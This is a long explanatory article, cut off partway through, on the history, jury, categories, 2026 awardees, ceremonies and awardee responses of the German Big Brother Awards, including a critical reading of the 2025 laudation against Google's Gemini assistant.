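# The German Big Brother Awards: how they began, how they are given and what they achieve

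## Where the German awards came from and what they are for

The German Big Brother Awards are satirical prizes for companies, institutions and people whom a jury accuses of violating privacy. Digitalcourage, a digital-rights association in Bielefeld, has given them every year since 2000. Each awardee gets a laudation, an accusation written as a speech of praise. The organisers say on the BigBrotherAwards website that they target those who "act in a prominent and sustained way to invade people's privacy", who sell personal data, or who use data for something other than its original purpose. The Germans took the name and most of the format from Britain. The name refers to the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's novel *1984*.

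### The British awards of 1998

Privacy International, a London campaign group that began in 1990 as a watchdog on surveillance, held the first Big Brother Awards on 26 October 1998. Big Brother Awards Austria's *Big Brother Awards International* (2001), a list of the early ceremonies, gives the exact date. In *Privacy Int'l Big Brother Awards Doled Out*, Gold (1998) reported for the Newsbytes news service that 250 guests came to the London School of Economics to see awards in five categories: corporation, local government, national government, product and lifetime achievement.

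Newham Council in London received the local government award for equipping its 140 street cameras with facial-recognition software. The Department of Trade and Industry received an award for a plan to let the police obtain the keys to encrypted data through a third party. The lifetime award went to Menwith Hill, the listening station that the American National Security Agency (NSA) operated in Yorkshire, for forty years of intercepting private communications. The trophy was a boot stamping on a human head. No winner came to collect one. Earlier that day, an activist had tried to deliver the department's trophy to its headquarters, and the guests watched a video of police dragging him out.

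Privacy International also gave five positive prizes that evening, the "Winstons", named after Winston Smith, the hero of *1984*. One went to Lindis Percy, whom the police had arrested more than 150 times over her campaign against Menwith Hill. Another went to Esther Bull, a 19-year-old student who had found her landlord's video camera behind a two-way mirror in her bathroom. Britain had no privacy law, so the authorities could prosecute the landlord only under rules about bad landlords. Statewatch (2000), announcing the third British ceremony, described the Winstons as prizes both for people who had defended privacy and for people who had lost it.

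Simon Davies, the group's director, wanted other countries to hold awards too, and told Gold that members in the United States, France, Austria and Germany would soon announce dates of their own. Awards followed in Washington in April 1999, in Vienna that October and in Germany a year later.

### Why FoeBuD took up the idea

In 2000 Digitalcourage was still called FoeBuD, short for a German phrase that means roughly "association for the promotion of public moving and unmoving data traffic". The name was a joke about the language used by the state post office, which held the telephone monopoly. The association used the name from its founding in 1987 until November 2012, by which time hardly anyone outside the hacker scene understood the joke.

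FoeBuD grew out of an art gallery in Bielefeld run by the artists Rena Tangens and padeluun. In 1985 the gallery hosted members of the Chaos Computer Club, the German hacker association. Tangens (2020), in *40 Years of the German Privacy Movement*, recalls that the visitors connected a computer to the telephone line with a home-made modem and read the next day's news on the *Washington Post*'s server. Over the following decade, the local group that formed around such evenings ran a bulletin board, BIONIC, where people could exchange email and publish their own texts. It worked with the programmers of Zerberus, the board's software, which kept even the system operators from reading users' private messages. The group also translated the manual of the encryption program PGP into German, and during the Yugoslav wars its computer in Bielefeld relayed messages between peace activists whose countries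 had cut the telephone lines to one another.

Then the web arrived, and with it large commercial providers such as AOL. Tangens writes that by the end of the 1990s there was no longer a market for privacy-friendly access software, so FoeBuD could no longer protect people through the design of the programs they used. The German awards began at that point, more or less by accident. In 1999 the journalist Christiane Schulzki-Haddouti, who was writing about the British awards for the technology news site Heise, rang FoeBuD to ask why Germany had none and whether the group would like to organise them. The group agreed immediately, and felt bound to go ahead after Schulzki-Haddouti used "We will do it" as her headline.

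Tangens told that story two decades later, so an interview from August 2001, ten months after the first ceremony, is closer to what the organisers were thinking at the time. In *Nobody wants that honour*, Cornelia Sollfrank (2001) asked her at a hacker meeting in the Netherlands why they had chosen an award. Tangens replied that they wanted people to see that privacy concerns everyone, and that an award draws the media and lets a jury show the dangers through examples. She said the point was to cause changes, above all to get legislation adapted to new technology, and not to denounce anybody.

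Sollfrank then asked whether all the awardees had broken the law. Not all of them had, and Tangens did not think they needed to have. Enforcing the law was the job of data protection officials. FoeBuD was interested in the grey area of practices that keep to the letter of the law but are still unacceptable, and in technologies that make possible abuses nobody has yet committed.

Her example was Payback, a loyalty card with 12 million members and partners that ranged from supermarkets and petrol stations to an internet provider. By merging the partners' data, its operator could build a comprehensive profile of each customer. Applicants signed in three places, the last time to allow the use of their details for advertising and market research. Tangens said that this last signature released the company from following data protection law. Strictly, the law still applied, because consent is one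 of the things that make such processing lawful, but her complaint still holds, since a signature on a form was enough to legalise the whole profile.

The complaint is based on a German legal idea, informational self-determination. In the early 1980s the West German government planned a census, and many people refused to cooperate. Some remembered what the Nazis had done with the censuses of 1933 and 1939, while others did not see why the state should know the size of their flat. Opponents called for a boycott and challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. On 15 December 1983 the court stopped the census and derived from human dignity and the free development of the personality a right to decide for oneself how one's personal data are disclosed and used. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what others record about them will try not to stand out. Someone who expects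 the authorities to register those who attend a political meeting may stay at home, which harms democracy as well as the individual.

Payback could obviously reply that a customer who signs the form is exercising exactly this right. FoeBuD argued in *Die BigBrotherAwards*, an information sheet from about 2003, that people whom companies constantly observe and supply with tailored offers come to behave as the companies expect, so the matter is not a private one that each person can bargain over without harming others. FoeBuD attributed these conclusions to the court, which stretches the judgment somewhat. The concrete example in the passage it quoted is a citizen who fears registration by an authority, and FoeBuD added the shopper with tailored offers. The addition is defensible, but the two cases differ in at least one important way, because a shopper could decline the card, whereas a household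 that refused the census risked a fine.

### The first ceremony

FoeBuD held the first German ceremony on 26 October 2000, two years to the day after London's and on the same evening as ceremonies in Vienna and Zurich. It took place in the Bunker Ulmenwall, a Bielefeld music venue that the group had long used. In *Data protection over the long haul*, his Heise article on the awards' first 25 years, Borchers (2025) calls the venue a small cellar.

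The Chaos Computer Club, the German Association for Data Protection and FITUG, an association concerned with information technology and society, also took part. According to Tangens's 2020 account, the computer scientists' group FIfF and the International League for Human Rights were involved from the beginning too. FoeBuD's own sheet dates from much closer to the event and is probably right that FIfF joined in February 2001 and the League in 2003. The confusion may have arisen because Rolf Gössner, whom the organisers now list under the League, sat on the first jury.

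FoeBuD paid for everything itself, including the mailings, the website and the research. The organisers were all volunteers and, Tangens writes, did not know whether they could fund the event. By the summer of 2001 they had applied to several institutions for public money, arguing that a democracy ought to pay for its own preservation. In 2020, however, Tangens counted the absence of state funding among the things that protect the awards from pressure.

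Payback was among the first winners. BigBrotherAwards' *Premiere with a bonus*, the organisers' page on the first year, names its operator, Loyalty Partner, and says this award drew much of the later media attention. The 2001 interview supports the date, since Tangens spoke of the Payback award as already given and only one German ceremony had taken place by then.

The evidence that Eckart Werthebach, then Berlin's senator of the interior, received an award is weaker. Borchers reports that he was given one in 2000 for expanding telephone surveillance with IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a mobile phone mast to identify nearby phones. Borchers is a specialist reporter and there is no particular reason to doubt him, but he was writing 25 years later. The national railway, Deutsche Bahn, also received an award, and according to BigBrotherAwards' *jockel*, the jurors jockel and padeluun gave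 the laudation together.

Thompson (2000), in *Apache wins Big Brother award*, covered the German, Austrian and Swiss ceremonies for the British technology site The Register. She led with the award to the makers of Apache, then the world's most popular web server software. A jury had found the software's default settings irresponsible. Nobody turned up to accept an award in any of the three cities.

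### What the Germans kept and what they changed

FoeBuD kept much of the British format, including the name, the ceremony, the mixture of government and business targets and the lifetime award. Tangens's insistence on going beyond provable abuse also had a British precedent. The Department of Trade and Industry had received its award for a plan, and the 1998 product award went to WatCall, a program that used telephone records to sort people into "friendship networks" and so avoided the legal requirements for a phone tap.

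The categories changed slightly. In 2001 Tangens listed awards for communication and for the region, as well as a "scene award" for technicians and insiders, which let the jury criticise its own community.

She was also uneasy about the name. She told Sollfrank that Big Brother is *the* metaphor for an all-powerful police state, while FoeBuD was just as worried about corporations, whose methods are often subtler. The organisers kept the name because even people who have never read Orwell's novel know the phrase. The same unease may explain why the text on their trophy comes from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel in which people are controlled mostly through comfort and pleasure.

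The biggest departure from the original was dropping the Winstons, the positive prizes. Borchers counts only one positive prize in 25 years of German awards, the "Julia and Winston Award" of 2014. It went to Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had exposed the agency's mass surveillance the year before. (Julia is Winston Smith's lover in the novel.) Other countries stayed closer to the original. Big Brother Awards Austria's *The 1999 Big Brother Awards USA* records that the first American ceremony included positive "Brandeis" awards, and the Czech organisers still give a positive prize.

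### The "Oscars" label

The organisers quote a compliment from the French newspaper *Le Monde* in almost everything they publish about the awards, but the wording varies. BigBrotherAwards' *Success Story* gives it as "Oscars for surveillance", while the foot of the same website has "Oscars for data leeches". The German version is *Oscars für Datenkraken*. A *Datenkrake*, literally a "data octopus", is an organisation that collects everybody's information.

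Tangens gives the fullest account of how the awards came to be called "The Oscars for surveillance". She recalls that a staff writer from *Le Monde* came from Paris for the first ceremony and used the phrase as his headline. Gössner (2021) gives the same wording and also dates it to 2000. Neither quotes the original French, and the article has not been traced, so the account depends on the memory of two people who helped to run the event.

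FoeBuD itself seems to have introduced the word *Datenkraken* ("data octopuses"). Its sheet of about 2003 has the subtitle "The 'Oscars' for *Datenkraken*" and doesn't mention *Le Monde*, and EFF, the American digital-rights group, attributes the phrase to the people who hand out the prizes. Most likely, *Le Monde* called the awards the Oscars for surveillance, FoeBuD replaced "surveillance" with its own favoured term, and people later credited the newspaper with both versions. Anyone who wants to quote *Le Monde* is safer using the "surveillance" version, preferably with the qualification "as the organisers recall".

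### The awards today, in Germany and elsewhere

The organisers count roughly 150 German awardees since 2000 and say that Big Brother Awards have taken place at some time in 19 countries. The country figure is plausible. In January 2001 Privacy International counted ten ceremonies in six countries. Humanistische Union's *10. Verleihung der BigBrotherAwards in Deutschland* (2009), from a civil-rights group with a seat on the German jury, lists 14 countries besides Germany, among them South Korea, Bulgaria and New Zealand. EFF's list adds Denmark, Belgium and Japan, which brings the total to 18, including Germany.

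The awards are still given in at least one other country, the Czech Republic, although Borchers wrote in 2025 that they had long since ended in other countries while the Bielefeld gala went on. That may be fair as a general impression, and Britain, where the awards began, is not known for them now. But the Czech group Iuridicum Remedium held its 21st edition in Prague on 14 March 2026, after choosing from around 60 nominations from the public, as EDRi's *Czech Big Brother Awards 2025* (2026) reports. Volkswagen received an award for leaving data on the movements of its electric cars freely accessible on an Amazon server, a leak that the Chaos Computer Club had been the first to point out. The positive prize went to students in Brno who had resisted a plan to make them renew their student cards through a mobile app.

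## Choosing the awardees and writing the case against them

Anyone can nominate an awardee. BigBrotherAwards' *Nominate* asks only for a name and a reason, with pointers to further information if possible. People can send nominations by web form, email, fax or post. The organisers offer a PGP key for encrypting email and ask for large collections of documents to be sent by post.

Nominators can leave out their name and address, but the jury then has nobody to ask when something is unclear. The organisers appeal for insider knowledge, misconfigurations and "incriminating logs" in *BigBrotherAwards Deutschland*, a Chaos Computer Club notice for visitors to one of the club's events. An employee who passes on a log file has good reason to stay anonymous, but is also the person the jury most needs to question before it accuses the employer in public.

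Much less is known about the next steps. *Vorbereitungen der BBA 2015* (BigBrotherAwards, 2015), a short note published before that year's gala, reports that all the nominations were in and that the jury had withdrawn to deliberate. It describes the jury's research only in promotional terms, as digging in the dark corners of the digital world. There seem to be no published voting rules, shortlists or criteria, and it is unclear whether the jury puts its allegations to a nominee before the ceremony. The closest thing to a criterion is the organisers' stated focus on prominent and sustained invasions of privacy. Some awardees do not fit even that, such as a merger that had not taken place and so could not have invaded anyone's privacy.

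### Who sits on the jury

The regular jury had four members in 2026. Rena Tangens is Digitalcourage's policy director. Frank Rosengart, a software developer and member of the Chaos Computer Club, has been a juror since 2002. Thilo Weichert, a former data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, represents the German Association for Data Protection (DVD) and the expert group Netzwerk Datenschutzexpertise. Elisabeth Niekrenz is a lawyer in Leipzig who sues for compensation on behalf of people whose privacy has been violated.

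BigBrotherAwards (2026) also lists the political scientist Ralf Bendrath under the heading "Jury" as a guest speaker, and Teckids, a community of children, teenagers and adults interested in technology, as a guest contributor. In *Fielmann und Apollo Optik erhalten „Überwachungs-Oscar“*, an article for the news site netzpolitik.org, Scheibchen (2026) counted five jurors, presumably the four regulars and Bendrath. Before the 2025 gala, BigBrotherAwards (2025) listed the computer scientist Katharina Just alongside the other jurors, but afterwards BigBrotherAwards (2025) called her a guest laudator. The jury therefore seems to have a fifth place for a guest, though it is unclear whether the guest can vote.

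The jury used to be larger. DW's *Big Brother Awards* (2012), a report by the German international broadcaster, says it had seven members, and BigBrotherAwards (2012) lists them. Tangens and padeluun represented FoeBuD, Sönke Hilbrans and Frans Valenta the DVD, Rosengart the Chaos Computer Club, and Rolf Gössner the International League for Human Rights. The seventh member was Peter Wedde, a professor in Frankfurt.

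In 2012, two of the seven jurors came from the association that runs the awards. In 2026, two of the four regular jurors did, counting Weichert. The jury list gives him other affiliations, but Digitalcourage's *Transparenzbericht* (2025) states that he has chaired the association jointly with Daniela Schlegel since July 2024. Its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), still lists him on the board in July 2026 and names eight people who lobby for the association, among them Tangens, Weichert and padeluun. The lobbying is modest, at less than half a full-time post and between 30,001 and 40,000 euros in 2025. But Digitalcourage lobbies federal ministries, and the 2026 jury gave an award to a federal minister. An awardee could fairly say that some of the judges were already campaigning on the other side.

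Bendrath's position raises a different question, because he advises the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament on civil liberties, justice and home affairs, and one of the 2026 awards went to the Digital Omnibus, a package of EU legislation on which that group has a vote. But few people know the subject better. From 2009 to 2018 he advised Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Most people who understand these matters well enough to judge them have taken a side, including most of the panel. Weichert has run a data protection authority, Niekrenz fights online tracking in court, and Rosengart writes communications software for a living.

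The jury looks independent of the companies and ministries it accuses, but not very independent of Digitalcourage. The association describes itself as independent of third parties and reports that no company or large private donor supplied more than a tenth of its income in 2023. Membership fees and donations made up about 85 percent of the 1.3 million euros it took in that year. These figures are good evidence that a company couldn't pay to stay off the list, but they don't address the overlap between the jury and the association, and the organisers have no known reply on that point. They do disclose the overlap, since the published biographies include both Weichert's board seat and Bendrath's job.

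### The categories

The categories change a good deal from year to year. In 2012, DW listed seven: Authorities and Administration, Communications, Politics, Consumer Protection, Technology, Working World and Economy. Only two of these, Technology and Authorities and Administration, were among the six categories in 2026. The other four were Civil Society, Europe/EU, "preventive" and "young & surveilled". Working World was still used in 2025.

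The jury probably often picks the awardee first and then finds a category to fit. A category called "What makes me really angry", which BigBrotherAwards' *Winners* lists for 2025, is hard to explain otherwise. Even the stable categories cover very different cases. The Technology award went to Gamma in 2012, and according to Rosengart's speech that year, the Egyptian secret police had used the company's FinFisher spyware against the opposition. BigBrotherAwards' *Technology* also lists a talking Barbie doll with a microphone and Wi-Fi in 2015 and, in 2022, the Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, for a use of blockchain that the jury considered senseless, a waste of energy and a data protection problem.

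This flexibility means the jury doesn't have to choose a culprit for the economy section in a year without a good candidate. It also makes the categories an unreliable guide to trends. For example, that no workplace award was given in 2026 isn't evidence that employers have stopped monitoring their staff.

### What received an award in 2026

The ceremony took place on 25 September 2026. The last column of the table gives the state of each matter at that time.

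| Category | Awardee | Accusation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities and Administration | Alexander Dobrindt, federal interior minister | Turning the tax ID into a universal personal number that lets authorities link their records | Planned |
| Technology | Apollo Optik and Fielmann | Selling Meta's camera glasses | Happening |
| Civil Society | Northern Protestant Church | Making its parishes use Microsoft services | Happening |
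| Europe/EU | Digital Omnibus | Weakening EU data protection law | Bill |
| Preventive | Deutsche Telekom | Preparing to merge with its subsidiary T-Mobile US | Under discussion |
| Young & surveilled | Social media bans for young people | Requiring age checks that collect more personal data | Planned |

Four of the awards were for proposals, and only the opticians and the church were already doing what the jury objected to.

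Meta makes the glasses and the two optician chains only sell them, but Niekrenz, who gave the laudation, argued that the shops had turned a gadget for geeks into something people can try on in any German pedestrian zone. Scheibchen reports that she called the chains complicit. In *Big Brother Award wegen Smart Glasses*, Bergt (2026) reports that she called the glasses "disguised stalkerware". (Stalkerware is software for secretly spying on someone, often a partner.) Scheibchen describes men who used such glasses to film women unnoticed in gyms and swimming pools. Another reason for choosing the opticians, which the jury may not have had in mind, is tactical, since a high-street optician depends on the trust of local customers in a way that Meta does not.

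The jury took up a scandal that others had already raised. Six weeks earlier, the digital rights group HateAid had filed a criminal complaint against Meta's management, Fielmann, Apollo and others, according to Reuters' *German advocacy group lodges criminal complaint over Meta AI glasses* (2026). A complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate. *Résultats des Big Brother Awards Allemagne 2026* (anubis, 2026), published on a French free-software site, summarises the legal argument that German law makes it an offence to make or sell devices for recording people without their knowledge. Meta's glasses have a small light that signals some recordings, but Hamburg's data protection authority had found it insufficient. Only the courts can decide whether that makes the glasses illegal to sell.

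The jury objects to the church handing its members' data to an American company, because the data reveal their religion. The policy covers parishes in three northern states and, by anubis's figure, affects nearly 17,000 people. The jury's argument about Dobrindt's tax number resembles the complaint against the 1983 census, because a number shared by every authority would make it easy to link records that citizens had given for separate purposes.

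The youth award is the newest part of the ceremony. Teckids first took part in 2025, with sketches about iPads in schools and WhatsApp. Borchers reports that they criticised both for shutting out people who don't use them. In 2026 they performed a piece against social media bans. They argued that bans protect nobody, that age checks force users to reveal more about themselves, and that non-commercial alternatives such as the Fediverse, a network of independently run servers, would suffer. anubis writes that the young people choose the target themselves. If so, the main jury does not decide this award, although Teckids also has adult members.

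### Awards without a completed act or a culprit

Awards for mere plans go back to the British ceremony of 1998, although the organisers present Deutsche Telekom's preventive award as unprecedented. The label may be new. The Telekom award also differs from the others in how little the jury had to judge. The merger talks were still at an early stage in April 2026, according to *Deutsche Telekom Weighs Mega Merger With T-Mobile US* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. Telekom already owned 52.8 percent of T-Mobile US, according to the company statement *Deutsche Telekom welcomes T-Mobile’s growth outlook* (Leigers, 2026). The jury feared that a full merger would put Germany's telephone network under American surveillance law, including Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows US agencies to collect foreigners' communications through American providers. But the organisers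 write that the consequences depend on the specifics of the deal.

The case for an early award is that criticism is easiest for everyone to act on before contracts are signed, and nearly useless afterwards. But Telekom can truthfully reply that it has done nothing, and if the merger collapses over its price, the award will look like a success without having prevented anything. The Digital Omnibus is much better suited to a warning, because it is a bill with a published text that critics can quote and legislators can still amend. According to anubis, the jury objected that the package would narrow the definition of personal data and let companies train AI on people's data without their consent.

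Some awards have no culprit. In 2025 one went to the phrase "bureaucracy reduction" (*Bürokratieabbau*). Borchers places it in a new category called "Newspeak", after the official language in Orwell's novel, while the organisers list it as "Cutting Bureaucracy" under "What makes me really angry". Their website has a "Newspeak" category, but its English page, BigBrotherAwards' *Newspeak*, shows no awardee, so they may have changed their minds about the label. The 2012 communications award went to "the Cloud", as a trend that takes away people's control over their data. In 2024 the jury gave an award to the concept of technology paternalism. According to the laudation, BigBrotherAwards' *Technology Paternalism*, the most dangerous type is technology that patronises people so smoothly that they don't notice.

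The jury argued that companies use a popular phrase about bureaucracy to get rid of rules they dislike, including data protection. No single company is responsible for that, so an award to one lobby group would have missed the point. But naming and shaming requires a target that can feel shame, respond and change its behaviour, which a phrase cannot do. Also, not everyone who complains about paperwork wants to abolish privacy law. Tangens used the speech mostly to demand that public authorities, schools and companies move away from Microsoft, Google and Amazon as fast as possible. It worked as a political speech, but it is doubtful whether it needed to be an award. The Digital Omnibus award a year later was a related complaint about deregulation, but it was aimed at a particular bill. Scheibchen also named the European Commission as the awardee, so there was someone who could respond to the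 accusation.

### The case against Gemini

The jurors seem to divide the laudations by their fields of expertise. The contents page of FIfF-Kommunikation (2025), FIfF's magazine, credits the 2025 speech on technology to Rosengart, the one on public authorities to Niekrenz, the one on the workplace to Just and the one on social media to Weichert. Rosengart's speech was about Gemini, the AI assistant Google was installing on Android phones in place of Google Assistant.

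Rosengart's *Google* opens with a joke, asking Google, as Little Red Riding Hood might, why it has such big ears. Its first factual claim is that Gemini arrives through software updates and, since most phones install those automatically, replaces the old assistant practically overnight and without notification. It is fair to complain that users did not ask for the change. "Without notification" is less certain, because Google emailed users in mid-2025 about a related change, which from 7 July let Gemini help with phone calls, messages and WhatsApp even if they had switched off the activity setting. The organisers' word "compulsorily" also goes too far, since the speech later explains how to deactivate the assistant.

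Next Rosengart argues that Gemini is worse than its predecessor because most of the processing happens on Google's servers. This overstates the difference, since the old Assistant also relied heavily on those servers. Rosengart's stronger point is about what Google does with the data, and it rests on a quotation from the company's terms for Gemini. In the laudation's translation, they state that "your conversations with Gemini apps will be read by our examiners", who add comments and process the text to improve the product. Taken literally, that would cover every conversation, which no workforce could read, and the speech gives no figure for the actual share. But Google's own terms do include both human review and training. Rosengart also gives a storage period of up to three years, which is not part of the quotation.

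The argument is weakest where it moves from conversations with Gemini to conversations with other people. The organisers' summary warns that the data "could include full chat histories", without consent from the people at the other end. The passage Rosengart quotes concerns what users say to the assistant. A friend's WhatsApp message would reach an examiner only if it became part of such an exchange, for example because the user asked Gemini to summarise or answer it. That is plausible, and the friend would have had no say. But the quotation does not establish that Google routinely collects whole message histories, and a listener could easily think that it does.

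The middle of the speech strays from privacy. Rosengart speculates that Google wants users' texts so that it can avoid the copyright disputes over other training data. Rosengart also claims that a single AI query consumes "quantities in the kilowatt range", although a kilowatt measures power, not energy consumption. The speech then returns to privacy with a warning that a model might repeat fragments of its training data, such as a password, to a stranger. Rosengart calls this improbable but says it has already happened with AI models, without naming a case that involves Gemini. The speech also mentions Google's assurance that it recognises and excludes such data.

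The speech then quotes Google's own advice to users, "Do not include any confidential information or data, which examiners should not see." Borchers quotes the same warning in slightly different words, so there is little doubt that it is genuine. Google presumably wrote it to inform users and protect itself. Rosengart treats it as an admission that the company puts an assistant among people's private messages and then advises them to keep private matters away from it. The speech offers "a better tip", which is to deactivate Gemini, restrict its access and hope for the best.

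Quoting Google's own notice is effective, since Google can hardly dispute its own words. It is also a little unfair, because data protection law requires companies to tell people what happens to their data, and a vaguer notice would have given Rosengart less to quote. The contradiction is still real, since a warning does not help someone whose friend uses Gemini.

Rosengart never names a law that Google has broken. The remark about missing consent comes closest to a legal judgement, but it leaves the question under the GDPR unanswered. For the demand, Rosengart cites Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messenger Signal, who wants manufacturers and AI developers to provide effective protection and a right to object. Not alleging a breach fits what Tangens said in 2001 about the grey area between the illegal and the unacceptable, and it allows Google to reply that it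 has kept to the rules.

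## Holding the ceremony and handling the replies

The organisers present the awards at a gala in Bielefeld. In 2026 it took place on 25 September in the Hechelei, an events hall on the grounds of a former spinning mill. The 2025 gala was held there too. For that event, the organisers sold tickets through Digitalcourage's online shop, opened the doors at 5.30 p.m. and offered a livestream with simultaneous translation into English. The 2026 gala was probably similar. The title of the recording includes the time 17:55, presumably when the stream began. People who missed the gala can watch all of it without using YouTube, because Digitalcourage hosts the recording on its own site with the free video software PeerTube.

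### The programme

Laudations take up most of the evening, with other acts in between. In 2026 the young people of Teckids performed their piece against social media bans, and padeluun, who has left the jury but is still Digitalcourage's artistic director, contributed a poem called "The Total Account", which BigBrotherAwards bills as "Surveillance Slam Poetry". It is about how people who look at cameras, laws and databases one at a time can miss that together they form an infrastructure of control. A poem may suit that complaint better than an award because it doesn't have to single out a culprit.

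The 2019 gala is better documented. Lisken (2019), in *German Big Brother Awards*, a report by a member of Digitalcourage, describes how the organisers borrowed the stage of the Bielefeld theatre and adapted the set of an operetta that had opened the night before. According to Hügel (2019), in *BigBrotherAwards 2019*, the journalist Golineh Atai presented the evening. (The organisers' website puts it in the Stadthalle, a different building, which is probably a slip.)

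That year the jury gave no workplace award. Instead, the juror Peter Wedde explained in an interview on stage why such cases are hard to expose. He said that the media consider a single employee's complaint too small, internal alarm systems keep the big cases inside the company, and many firms have no works council. The programme also had a regular slot for "reprimands and honourable mentions", which covers matters that fall short of an award. BigBrotherAwards (2019) reports reprimands for mood-tracking apps and Berlin's transport company, among others, and praise for Jens Ernst, an IT consultant who had publicised careless handling of patient data. The German awards dropped the regular positive prizes of the British original, but still use this slot to recognise people who have done something right.

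About 300 people attended in 2012, according to DW. Digitalcourage says about 30 extra volunteers help prepare the awards and its other events, which together brought in 4,948.63 euros in 2023. Ticket sales therefore probably cover little of the gala's cost, unless the association counts them as shop income. Its accounts don't list that cost separately.

### The audience award

Spectators can also choose which of the evening's awards shocked them most. In 2020 they chose the award given to the Conference of Interior Ministers, where Germany's federal and state interior ministers meet, for the plan for a lifelong personal identification number. BigBrotherAwards' *“Historical amnesia” shocks the most* reports that padeluun, in a very personal speech, said the plan reminded him of the darkest days of German history and contradicted the spirit of the constitution.

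Many respondents also named the award given to BrainCo and the Leibniz Science Campus Tübingen. They had developed headbands that supposedly measure pupils' concentration from their brain waves. Respondents often named the carmaker Tesla too. The organisers' report gives no vote counts, so it is unclear how close the result was.

The poll reflects the speeches as well as the cases, because the audience has just heard a juror make the strongest possible argument for each one. A worse abuse described in a dry laudation could easily lose to a lesser one described in a moving laudation. The voters also chose to spend an evening hearing about privacy violations, so the poll is not a reliable guide to what worries Germans in general. The audience's choice in 2020 has remained relevant, though. Six years later the jury gave Alexander Dobrindt his second award in two years for the similar tax ID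 plan.

### The trophy

Each awardee who comes to Bielefeld can take home a clay figure by Peter Sommer, an artist born in 1935 who taught at Bielefeld University until 2000. BigBrotherAwards' *A Sculpture that invites to a Conversation* describes a faceless figure with hunched shoulders. A screen covered in etched numbers cuts through its body, and a band of lead ties it to the screen. Humanistische Union describes the screen as a pane of glass. A long gash runs down the figure's back, where the spine should be. Sommer made every copy slightly different.

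The numbers are letters written in hexadecimal code, a notation programmers use. They spell out a passage from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* about sleep-teaching, in which the state plays recordings to sleeping children until they are content with the caste it bred them for. Beta children learn that they are glad not to be Alphas, because Alphas work so hard, and that they don't want to play with Deltas. The organisers see a parallel with corporate marketing, in which people willingly take part because they expect to benefit. Tangens says they wanted the Payback award to break the illusion that collecting points is just fun with a free frying pan at the end.

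The organisers call the sculpture an invitation to a conversation. They thought the British trophy, a boot stamping on a head, left no way out, whereas Sommer's figure could in principle free itself. They hope that awardees who come to collect it will listen to the arguments and realise how far they interfere with other people's basic rights and, in the end, their own.

It is hard to see any of this in the object itself, because a faceless body in lead bonds looks about as hopeless as the boot. The idea is much clearer in the free, unbound version of Sommer's figure, which was given only once, to Thilo Weichert in 2015, as thanks for his work for data protection and on the jury. The missing spine is also ambiguous. The organisers say that the figure represents a person caught in the data stream, but an awardee might well take the missing spine as a comment on their own character, especially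 since padeluun told DW in 2012 that awardees "sometimes" have a backbone, "but it's seldom".

### How awardees find out

Lisken writes that Digitalcourage notifies awardees before the public learns of the award, and that they are free to react as they like, even before the gala. Journalists also get advance information under an embargo. This explains how Scheibchen could publish a report at 18:10, about 15 minutes into the 2026 gala, that already quoted Niekrenz's speech on the camera glasses.

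Advance notice lets an awardee prepare an answer, and those who attend can give it in an interview on stage. It does much less to prevent mistakes, because the jury has already made its decision and would have to rewrite a speech at short notice if the company pointed out an error. It would be better for the jury to ask for the company's version before deciding.

### Who comes and who stays away

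Most awardees don't attend the ceremony. None came to the first one or to the 2012 ceremony, and in 2009 Humanistische Union described a symbolic handover to mostly absent awardees. By 2015 only Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom and the Census Commission had accepted the award. In other cases the organisers delivered the sculpture later or sent a framed picture of it.

Awardees have understandable reasons to stay away. A representative would have to listen to a prepared accusation, in front of an audience that largely agrees with it, and then improvise a reply. The organisers also call awardees "data leeches" and "data rogues" in their publicity, which fits badly with the offer of a conversation. But if a company sends nobody, the jury's version goes unanswered in the room and on the recording.

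When Microsoft received the lifetime award in 2002, it sent its data protection officer to the ceremony. *Big Brother Lifetime Award Goes To Microsoft* (D4C5CE, 2002), a pseudonymous reader's post on the technology site Slashdot, is the main account. The officer criticised how Microsoft had communicated about its Media Player and about digital rights management, the technology that restricts what people can do with music and films they have bought. But he defended the technology itself as crucial for modern business models. D4C5CE thought the whole approach was flawed, not just the advertising. The post is plainly hostile to Microsoft, which if anything makes its report of the officer's self-criticism more believable. D4C5CE also notes that the officer fared better than the previous year's awardees in Austria, whose prize included live cockroaches.

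The reply made sense for the company. Admitting to poor communication does a company little harm, and the officer got credit for attending without conceding anything about the product.

In 2015 the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, and his predecessor, Hans-Peter Friedrich, received the politics award for what the jury called sabotage of the planned European data protection regulation. De Maizière did not come to the gala, so Tangens and padeluun took the sculpture to the German Protestant Church Assembly in Stuttgart, where Tangens explained the reasons for the award again in a speech. According to BigBrotherAwards, padeluun then met the minister beside a stage and politely asked whether he would take it after all. "No way!" he replied loudly. The attempt was enterprising, but a politician approached by surprise was unlikely to discuss the regulation.

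No awardee seems to have gone to court over a laudation. The supermarket chain Lidl came closest to threatening legal action, after it received an award in 2004 for its treatment of employees. Jungle World, a left-wing weekly, repeated one of the allegations, that Lidl forbade its Czech staff to go to the toilet during working hours, except for menstruating women who wore a visible headband. Lidl denied this and reserved the right to take legal steps, a stock phrase in German press statements. It is not clear whether the company meant steps against the jury or against the media that had first reported the story. No awardee attended that year's ceremony, which Statewatch's *Germany* (2004) dates to 29 October.

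Scheibchen's report on the 2026 awards contains no reply from any of the awardees. According to the report, Fielmann and Apollo apparently have no problem with the criticism, but the evidence is their advertising, in which Fielmann calls the glasses stylish "statement pieces" and Apollo calls them "iconic". This shows that they were still selling the glasses, but it isn't an answer to the jury. The report was published so early in the evening that it could hardly have included a later reply.

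### The dispute with Zeit Online

The fullest exchange between the jury and an awardee followed the 2019 consumer protection award to Zeit Online, the website associated with the weekly newspaper *Die Zeit*. The laudation (padeluun, 2019) is written as an open letter to the editor-in-chief, Jochen Wegner. Wegner had been a friend of Tangens and padeluun for many years, and the two had once slept in his living room while inline skating from Bielefeld to Bonn.

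Much of the letter concerns a project that padeluun admired. In 2017 Zeit Online launched "Germany Talks", which introduced neighbours with opposing political views so that they could argue face to face. About 28,000 people answered nine political questions to take part. A successor, "My Country Talks", offered the same format to partners in about fifty countries.

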